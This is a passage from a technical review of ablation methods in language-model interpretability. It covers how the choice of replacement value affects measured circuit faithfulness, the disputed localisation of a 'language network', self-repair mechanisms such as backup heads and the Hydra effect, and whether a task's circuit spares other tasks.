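Here L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's, and E averages over inputs from the task. No total ablation can do less harm on average than inserting the constant a*. This includes methods that insert random values, because their average harm is the average of the harm each value would do as a constant, and no constant does less harm than a*. Since no formula gives a*, Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

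They measured the gap on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small by ablating each head and MLP block separately. The table shows the median component's loss under optimal ablation as a share of its loss under each method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with that of counterfactual ablation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
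|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as is needed to delete the component's information, and mean ablation did three times as much. Resampling apparently did more damage than mean ablation, although it inserts only values the component normally produces. Counterfactual ablation came close to the optimum. The minimum damage was 88.9% of the damage it did to the median component, which supports Hanna and colleagues' preference for paired prompts. The median component probably contributes little to the task, so the ratios may differ for the heads that matter most.

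The ablation method also affects which circuits look good. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits with each method by ablating everything outside a candidate circuit. Among circuits of 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resample ablation. They also scored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had assembled by hand. Under each of the three older methods, a search algorithm found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the hand-made one, while under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less.

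Optimal ablation may make circuits look better than they are in this kind of test. The constants can't encode which names a particular sentence contains, but because Li and Janson fit them to IOI sentences, they can encode whatever all those sentences share. A small circuit could then score well partly because the constants supply context that the rest of the model normally computes. This is less of a problem when researchers ablate the circuit itself. Optimal ablation then estimates the least damage that removing the information could do, so if performance still collapses, the inserted value is unlikely to be the main reason. Li and Janson caution that some spoofing may remain, since every possible value of a unit might convey something to later layers.

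### Published circuits, scored again

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders took three circuits from the literature and varied the details of the tests, such as whether to ablate components or the connections between them. Suppose a circuit consists of heads A, B and C, with connections from A to B and from B to C. Ablating all other components leaves the direct connection from A to C in place, although it isn't part of the circuit, while ablating all other connections removes it.

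Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads, which gave a faithfulness of 87%. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, average faithfulness rose to nearly 150%, meaning the circuit produced a much larger logit difference than the full model. They could reproduce the 87% only by taking the ablation mean over about four prompts, and larger sets gave higher scores. They suspect that a mean over a few prompts still pushes the model towards particular wrong names, whereas a mean over many only erases the right one.

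The result also depends on how the scores are averaged. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue for computing the ratio for each sentence and then averaging. Suppose the model scores 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 4 and 3. The first method gives 7/4.1, or 171%, and the second gives the average of 100% and 3,000%, or 1,550%. On some real sentences, the circuit recovered more than 10,000% of the model's logit difference, so neither average describes a typical sentence.

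The second circuit, in a very small transformer without MLP blocks, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. The original test resampled the heads outside the circuit, and the circuit chose the right parameter for 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. The score dropped sharply when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders ablated connections instead of whole heads and kept the circuit's connections only at the token positions it specifies. It rose sharply again when they used means instead of resampled values.

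The third circuit, which Nanda and colleagues had located in Pythia 2.8B, performs factual recall by retrieving which of three sports a famous athlete plays. They had tested it by mean-ablating the connections outside it. Using resampled values instead of means reduced the score to zero. A model with no information about the athlete would still guess right a third of the time, but a resampled activation comes from a different athlete and steers the model towards a particular wrong sport, so the model does worse than chance.

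Ablating the sports circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods, so the evidence that recall depends on those components holds under both. The evidence that they are sufficient by themselves does not. Nanda and colleagues wanted only to find where recall happens, so the result against sufficiency does not refute their claim.

A good search algorithm can also score poorly when its ablation method doesn't match the one used to define the correct circuit. Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three circuit-finding algorithms on transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were available for comparison. They defined those circuits by zero ablation but ran the searches with resample ablation, which leaves in any information that all the inputs share, and the results were fairly weak. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders redefined the correct circuits by resample ablation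 and made two of the algorithms ablate connections instead of components. All three algorithms then recovered the circuits perfectly.

### A disputed language network

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al., 2024) claims that language models contain a counterpart to the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond much more to language than to music or arithmetic. Neuroscientists find these regions with a localiser, an experiment that compares brain activity under two conditions. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the same materials, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They treated each coordinate of the residual stream after each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions has 131,072 units. They ranked the units by a t-statistic, the difference between a unit's average activations in the two conditions divided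 by the uncertainty of that difference.

They then ablated the top 0.125% to 1% of units in ten models. With the top 1% ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating almost nothing but "fool". With the same number of random units ablated, it wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". On three benchmarks of grammar and comprehension, ablating the top 0.125% lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units.

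Hanna and colleagues argue that this damage doesn't show that the units form a language network. The ablation set the units to zero, which can do harm by itself. They also point to a few outlier neurons whose activations are up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. Models depend on these neurons so heavily that performance collapses when their values are stored less precisely. A method that looks for large differences in activation is prone to select them, and setting them to zero would ruin the model's language ability along with its other abilities.

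The random control does not address this objection, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units from those the localiser had not selected. If it selected the outliers, the control sets contained none. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, since masking a small number of critical neurons in its experiments made scores on every task collapse. However, the localiser ranks units by t-statistic, so size alone does not put a unit at the top. Multiplying a unit's activations by 20 multiplies both the difference and its uncertainty by 20, which leaves the statistic unchanged. The ranking does not exclude outliers either, so the localiser could still have selected them.

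Testing the ablated model on tasks that don't involve language could help to decide between the two explanations, but a text-only model receives every task in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that ablating the language units leaves a model unable to understand its input and so unable to do anything. This would happen whether the units carried language comprehension or were outliers. The units do respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but that does not show which tasks depend on them.

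AlKhamissi and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply. The closest to one is *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), which has the same senior author as the original paper. Jamaa and colleagues tested localisers for two other abilities. The arithmetic localiser contrasted hard problems with easy ones. The localiser for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. In 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, they set 1% of units to zero, choosing the most active, the least active or random ones.

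Ablating the most active units did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did. On the MATH mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing either the most active or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units from the arithmetic localiser did more damage than removing those from the theory-of-mind localiser. If "least active" means most negative, some of the least active units may have large negative activations, and setting them to zero would be a large disturbance. That would fit the outlier objection, but Jamaa and colleagues did not test this explanation. They conclude that their results cast doubt on contrast localisers in general. They did not retest the language localiser, so the original claim remains unresolved.

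### What a matched control corrects for

Li and Subramani's measure of necessity subtracts the damage from a random control, which leaves the damage that comes from the choice of units. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) ablates neurons selected for their role in recognising parts of speech in Llama-3. Ablating the neurons selected for verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For nouns the figures were 22.3% and 4.9%. The selected neurons clearly matter, but without the control, up to about a fifth of the effect on nouns would have been wrongly attributed to the choice of neurons.

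A random control set should at least have the same number of units as the circuit. Qwen and Llama cannot write coherent text without certain early layers, so a control set with more early units than the circuit could do more harm for that reason alone. Matching the number of units in each layer avoids this. Matching the typical size of the activations would address the outlier objection, which matching by number cannot. Researchers also need many random draws. A single draw from GPT-2 Small might include the first MLP block, whose removal alone spoils the IOI task, and the control would then look as damaging as the circuit. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over three random sets per model, and Jamaa and colleagues used 15.

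A more demanding control ablates units that the same method selected for a different task. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks across language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored every MLP neuron by attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching that multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron.

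They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with their values on the alternative problem and tested the model on each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

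Ablating these language neurons barely hurt performance in the other domains, so they can't be outliers whose removal breaks the whole model. But the result doesn't support the network that AlKhamissi and colleagues proposed, because Han and colleagues measured something narrower. Their method compares two versions of one problem, so it cannot select neurons that do the same thing in both, such as those needed to read any English sentence. That may be why their models could still reason without their language neurons, while the models in the earlier study could not follow the question.

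### Different circuits for the same task

The method used to select neurons can determine which capacity looks localised. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tries to separate Chinese from English in 17 models by ranking neurons on their activation multiplied by the gradient. Ablating the top neurons for Chinese hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the top neurons for English did not reliably hurt English more in 12 of them. This asymmetry reversed under a different way of scoring neurons, so it does not show that models store Chinese separately and English diffusely. The only conclusion that held under both methods was that most models contain some structure specific to a language.

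Even with one method and one task, the circuit can change with the input. Franco and colleagues (2026) found that circuits traced for individual IOI prompts fall into families, which suggests that different sentence templates lead to different circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such differences mean that the model computes the answer differently. They used a single copying task, in which the model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", and varied only how common the tokens were. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data, with a fifth mixed condition, and ran the search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

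Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term phantom specialisation for circuits that look specialised for one band but also work in others. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But when the circuits were tested outside their own bands, the connections found in only one band improved performance across all of them. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated searches within a single band also returned different circuits that did the same job.

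To check that their method could detect specialisation, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory. Direct ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern as the copying task. They did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component, so differences could still exist there.

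They ran into the same problem with connections as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit than when they kept only the connections that the search had selected. The looser test made incomplete circuits look nearly perfect and hid the differences between them.

A circuit found for a task may be one of several adequate descriptions, so two researchers who ablate "the" circuit may remove different parts, especially since two discovery methods can agree on very few components. This also weakens the evidence for separate recall and reasoning circuits, because Fartale and colleagues compared sets of heads found with two different templates, and circuits can differ that much without any difference in computation. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs would help check whether the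 computations differ.

### What an ablation report has to state

Suppose a report says that ablating a circuit reduced accuracy by 15%. To interpret that number, a reader needs the following:

- **The intact score and the floor.** A fall from 80% to 65% on a test with four options is 15 of the 55 points that the model could lose before it is merely guessing, or 27%. A 15% relative loss from 80% would leave 68%, so the report also has to say which kind of percentage it uses.
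- **The units removed, by number, share of the model and layer.** The share is a dose, and the 15% is one point on a curve.
- **The replacement value and the inputs behind it.** Zero, a mean over similar prompts and a mean over web text remove different things.
- **What the ablation cut.** It can remove whole components or single connections, and it can act at every token position or only at some.
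- **How the researchers found the circuit.** This includes the method, the prompts and whether repeated searches gave the same result. Accuracy on the prompts used for the search can overstate the effect, so the test needs separate ones.
- **The control.** A reader needs to know what the random sets had in common with the circuit, how many sets there were and how much their effects varied.
- **How the score was averaged.** Strong effects on a few sentences can produce the same mean as a moderate effect on all of them.

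Adding a second replacement method to this list takes little extra work. If the loss is 15% under mean ablation and 60% under zero ablation, much of the 60% probably comes from the zeros themselves.

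## Why does a capacity survive the loss of its circuit?

A model can still do most of a task after researchers ablate the circuit identified for it, even with a sensible replacement value and a matched control. In Fartale and colleagues' study, for example, disabling the recall circuit removed only 15% of the model's recall. The identified circuit may be missing components that carry part of the capacity. The model may use several routes to the answer at once. Or later components may change their outputs once the circuit is gone, which is called self-repair. Self-repair happens within a single forward pass while the weights stay fixed, unlike recovery through further training.

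### Components outside the circuit

Researchers deliberately leave some components out of a circuit, accepting a faithfulness below 1. If each component added its own share to the score, ablating a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 would leave 15% of the performance. The omitted components can therefore explain why 15% survives, but not why 85% does, because the circuit and the rest of the model would then each account for 85% of the whole.

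This limit does not apply to the recall circuit, because Fartale and colleagues selected its heads by attention statistics, not faithfulness. The components they left out could be enough to explain the recall that survived ablation.

A highly faithful circuit can still omit components that matter once other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller version of the IOI circuit without its backup heads or negative name movers. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56, while that of the 26-head circuit differed by 0.46. But when they removed the same heads from the small circuit and the full model, the full model did much better. It still contained components that the small circuit lacked, and these had hardly mattered until the other heads were removed.

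### Parallel routes

A capacity can also survive because the model uses two sources of information at once. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals about the repeated name: the name itself ("John") and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences in which only one signal was correct. With a random name and the right position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name and the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. An experimenter who destroyed only the name signal would see 69% of the logit difference survive, because the position signal can produce that much without it.

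*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports a similar remainder in how four chat models judge whether a statement is true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 18 had by far the clearest influence on the verdict. Setting it to its activation on the opposite statement reduced the model's preference for the correct verdict (the sum of the logit margins for a true and a false statement) from 7.78 to 3.67. Doing the same with a pair of neurons in each of the other three models left between 43% and 46% of the preference. Some of the remainder may come from other routes and some from later components that responded to the change.

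An experiment can distinguish these two possibilities. If a second route was already active, its components' outputs stay the same after the ablation, whereas in self-repair a later component's output changes. Researchers can therefore ablate the circuit and freeze the later components at the outputs they had in the intact model. If performance falls further than it does with ablation alone, the later components were making up for part of the loss.

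### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues were the first to come across self-repair in a language model circuit. They ablated all three name mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads. The name movers write the answer, so ablating them should have ruined the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

"Interpretability in the Wild" repeated its path-patching search on the ablated model and found that other heads now wrote the right name to the logits. It gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight that had no other role in the circuit and an effect above 2%, a cut-off it calls arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John". The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised it.

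In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups contribute. On their IOI sentences, removing the name movers lowered GPT-2 Small's logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the ablated model's logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response to the ablation does support the answer. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately.

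The backups gained 1.11, but freezing them caused a loss only about half as large, presumably because other components adjusted in response. The list of eight also seems incomplete, because freezing another eight heads caused a loss of 0.90. Gong and colleagues had selected these heads by how much more their removal matters once the name movers are gone (conditional co-ablation).

### The Hydra effect

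McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a much larger model and a different task. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance, both based on the logit of the model's top answer:

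- The **direct effect** is how much the logit would fall if the layer's own output were missing from the final sum and every other component kept its intact output.
- The **total effect** is how much the logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let all later components respond.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's output and may also disrupt later components that use it.

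In "The Hydra Effect", McGrath et al. (2023) resample-ablated one attention layer at a time and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

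The late MLP blocks contributed to the repair in another way. In the intact model, several of them lower the score of the top answer. After the ablation, the answer had less support and these blocks lowered its score less, which McGrath and colleagues call reduced erasure. Changes in attention made up much more of the response after ablations in earlier layers. After the ablation of layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLP blocks that lowered the answer's score less.

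In the middle layers, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If an attention layer contributed 1.0 to the logit directly, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Compensation grew almost linearly with the direct effect, most clearly at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of its variation. On average, compensation was incomplete at every layer after the 13th.

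### Copy suppression

The negative name movers show how a model can seem to repair itself even though no component takes over the lost work. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what one of them, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, does on ordinary web text, outside the IOI task. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already occurred in the sentence. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

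McDougall and colleagues tested this account by deleting everything the head does except these steps, and the reduced head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions. The head's weights also fit the account. When they gave the head a simplified input in which the model was predicting one particular token, the head attended most strongly to that token for 96% of the vocabulary.

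The same behaviour explains why head 10.7 appears to work against the right answer in the IOI task. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already occurred, so head 10.7 lowers its score. Ablating the name movers weakens this prediction, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and lowers its score less. The logit difference therefore falls by less than the name movers contributed. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution changed after this ablation. Head 10.7 and the other negative name mover, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total repair by later heads.

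The backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way:

| Head | When the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative name mover | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its score | Lowers the score less |
| Backup name mover | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its score | Raises the score more |

It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. The name movers write their prediction of "Mary" to the residual stream along a known direction, but most of the backup heads hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from what the heads read. Something else in the name movers' output must therefore control them.

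### Single heads on ordinary text

These studies covered narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single heads on ordinary text. For their main measurement, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, the dataset on which it had been trained. They resample-ablated each head in turn and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They define

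self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Self-repair is negative if the later components lower the logit further after the ablation.

Averaged over the text, the loss of many later-layer heads was partly repaired, both in Pythia and in other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Repair was seldom complete, so ablating a head usually still lowered performance. It also varied greatly from token to token. Ablating the same head might lead to almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the model did better without the head. For one head in layer 20 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect did not clearly indicate how much the logit would fall. Rushing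 and Nanda doubt that any single mechanism explains all of this and identify two that contribute.

The first is a side effect of normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the length of the vector. A head that supports the right answer often writes in the same direction as other components, so ablating it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that is left. If the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing after it responds, the change is

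Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. Rescaling by 2% offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution, even though no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda saw this shrinkage in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, S fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been supporting it. The replacement value therefore affects the amount of repair as well as the amount of damage.

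*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect, but cautions that the figure only indicates that the mechanism matters. The estimate covers the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect is largest, and the share for each token is capped at 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme. The paper also sometimes describes the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. If repair restores 0.6 of a direct effect of 1.0, a LayerNorm contribution of 0.3 is 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

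In other settings, LayerNorm matters much less. In the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to LayerNorm. When Gong and colleagues kept normalisation fixed at its values from the intact model, the IOI backup heads still showed about 80% of their increase in importance.

McGrath and colleagues saw the second mechanism in whole MLP blocks, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to single neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call the neuron's change anti-erasure.

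A few neurons often account for much of this repair. On more than 40% of the tokens where one Llama-7B head had its largest direct effect, the most helpful neuron alone made up for at least 10% of that effect, though each MLP block has 11,008 neurons. But the neurons involved change with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out. A researcher therefore cannot prevent the repair by adding a fixed list of neurons to the circuit.

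### One sentence in numbers

The mechanisms can act together on a single sentence. Suppose that GPT-2 Small, given the sentence about Mary and John, assigns "Mary" a logit 3.0 higher than "John". The numbers in this example are invented, but the experiments found changes of these kinds.

| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +2.0 | 0 |
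| Backup name movers | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Negative name movers | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| All other components | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Sum after LayerNorm rescaling | 3.0 | 2.52 |

The name movers have a direct effect of 2.0. If nothing else changed, removing them would leave a logit difference of 1.0. But the backups add 0.8 more than before and the negative name movers subtract 0.6 less, which brings the difference to 2.4. The residual stream also has a smaller norm, so layer normalization divides by a smaller number, which raises the difference by 5%, to 2.52.

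The observed drop is therefore 0.48, or 16%. Self-repair is −0.48 − (−2.0) = 1.52, of which 0.8 comes from the backups, 0.6 from the negative name movers and 0.12 from rescaling. Ranking components by the observed drop would place the three name movers below a head that contributed only 0.6 and whose loss was not repaired. If the later heads and the normalisation were frozen at their intact values, the drop would be the full 2.0.

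### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components behind self-repair already respond to the signal before any ablation, rather than staying idle until another component fails, as the word "backup" suggests. A single ablation can't show which description is right, because it compares only two states, with the signal and without it. So the researchers gradually weakened the signal of the neurons that carried the verdict, and found that later components changed roughly in proportion (their "affine law"). If a component had switched on at a threshold, its response would have stayed flat at first and then risen.

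Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if its support for the verdict rises as the signal weakens, and a relay if its support falls with the signal. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The relays make an ablation more damaging, so a measured drop reflects the balance between the two groups. The 81 were chosen for promoting or suppressing words for true and false, so the proportions may differ among other components.

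Other results point to a gradual response. In the experiment by Gong and colleagues, the backups already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before the ablation, more than a fifth of the total, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Pythia-410M when ten retrieval heads are removed one at a time. The net response of the backup heads grew with each step, while copy suppression weakened and had almost disappeared by the tenth.

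However, in the IOI circuit, the proportional rule held for only seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test, all of them counterweights. It also held only while the signal stayed between its normal value and the value for the opposite statement. Nor does the rule explain how the information reaches the backup heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removing the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the input of the selected backup heads did not produce the response that a full ablation did. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the backups do not simply detect a missing prediction.

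### Where repair comes from

Nobody ablates a model's heads in ordinary use, so it is not obvious why training would produce components that compensate for their loss. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as an explanation. This technique switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still compensated for ablated components, so dropout is not necessary for the effect. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor robustness in the same way.

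Rushing and Nanda discuss another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer updates a draft of the final prediction in the residual stream to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can then do the same job, and the first to detect the need for it does the job and leaves a signal that it is done. If that head is ablated, a later head does the job instead. This would explain why the IOI backups also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. It also fits Rushing and Nanda's finding that the backups began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

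The hypothesis cannot cover all components. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that heads with basic jobs, such as copying information from the previous token, don't seem to be repaired. They also measured only the repair of direct effects, so their results are weak evidence about heads that work mainly by passing information to other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. If the backups depend on the same information about "John" as the name movers do, ablating the S-inhibition heads should disable both groups. How much of a capacity survives may therefore depend on which part of its circuit the researchers remove.

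Some self-repair may be a side effect of mechanisms that have other functions. LayerNorm rescales any vector it receives, and copy suppression corrects overconfident copying. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was itself a function of the model, but later concluded that many cases may be by-products of activations that never occur in normal operation.

### What a small drop can show

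McGrath and colleagues describe two simple networks in which ablating a component x changes nothing. In one, a later component always subtracts whatever x adds, so x never contributes to the output. In the other, x supplies the answer, and a later component takes over only when x is missing. A small drop in performance after ablation therefore cannot show whether a component is unimportant or redundant, or whether other components made up for its loss. McGrath and colleagues add that networks may be more likely to withstand the ablation of their more important components.

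Rushing and Nanda think that this does limited harm to the search for circuits. Researchers only have to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. The search is more likely to miss borderline components, and components in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, as it is for the name movers.

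For the isolation claim, though, the observed drop is the right measurement, because that claim is about what the model can no longer do. The name movers write the answer in the intact model, but GPT-2 Small keeps 95% of its logit difference without them, so removing them does not switch the capacity off. Unless the experiment also tracks what the later heads do, removing the name movers does not support the claim that they take part in the task either.

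## Does removing one task's circuit spare other tasks?

If ablating a task's circuit isolates that task's function, it should leave the model's other abilities intact. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks and found that removing the attention heads and MLP blocks in one task's circuit reduced accuracy on the other tasks about as much as on that task. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for ten tasks had few connections in common. These results are compatible, because two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently.

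### Six tasks and their circuits

Two of Li and Subramani's six tasks, adding two-digit numbers and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", follow strict rules. Two others, IOI and CopyColors, require finding a detail in the prompt. CopyColors consists of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object that the prompt describes. The last two, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, are sets of science exam questions. The five models, which have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, are Qwen3 4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

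Li and Subramani looked for a separate circuit for each example. They paired every prompt with a corrupted one with a different answer, such as another addition problem, and scored each unit by attribution patching, the approximation that Han and colleagues used.

They used two versions, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP). EAP-IG averages the answer's sensitivity to the unit over five points between the corrupted prompt and the original, because the sensitivity at a single point can be misleadingly small. RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that preserves the total credit as it passes back from layer to layer.

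Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units on each example as that example's circuit. They did this for 1,000 examples of each task and defined the task's circuit, which they call a consensus, as the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188 per model) and another from single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model).

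They then set the task's circuit to zero, tested the model on 200 new examples and calculated necessity, the damage beyond that of a matched random control as a share of intact accuracy. To measure specificity, they compared a task's own circuit with the circuits for the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop on task A after ablating A's circuit − average drop on task A after ablating each other circuit

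Suppose ablating the Addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other five circuits one at a time lowers it by 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 points. These five drops average 55 points, so the gap is 5 points. In this example, addition depends heavily on its own circuit, but almost as heavily on the circuits for unrelated tasks.

### Stable or specific, but not both

The table shows results averaged over models and tasks, except for reuse, which is a median. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

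| Units and search method | Reuse | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation (points) | Gap, mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are stable from example to example but hardly task-specific. Under EAP-IG, components that appeared in all 1,000 example circuits made up 38.5% of an average example's circuit. The 5.4-point gap under RelP comes from the two Gemma models, where it is 13.1 and 13.7 points, while in the other three models it lies between −1.0 and 1.1.

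Neuron circuits are specific but unstable. Only a small fraction of the neurons that score highly on one addition problem also score highly on most others. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 85% of examples, reuse fell to almost zero. A neuron circuit can therefore show what most examples of a task have in common, but it omits most of what the model uses on any one of them.

Two tasks are exceptions to the averages. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged, so there was no damage whose specificity could be measured. The circuits for the logic task also showed little necessity, partly because some models did poorly on the task before ablation. Gemma 2 2B scored 51% on the test examples, where guessing between "true" and "false" would score about 50%.

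Ablating a circuit can harm other tasks even when it harms its own task much more. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55–72% of it on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks. Ablating another task's neuron circuit removed 26–31% of accuracy on these four tasks. This difference is strong evidence of specificity, but the isolation claim requires the other tasks to lose no accuracy.

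### Nearly every MLP block

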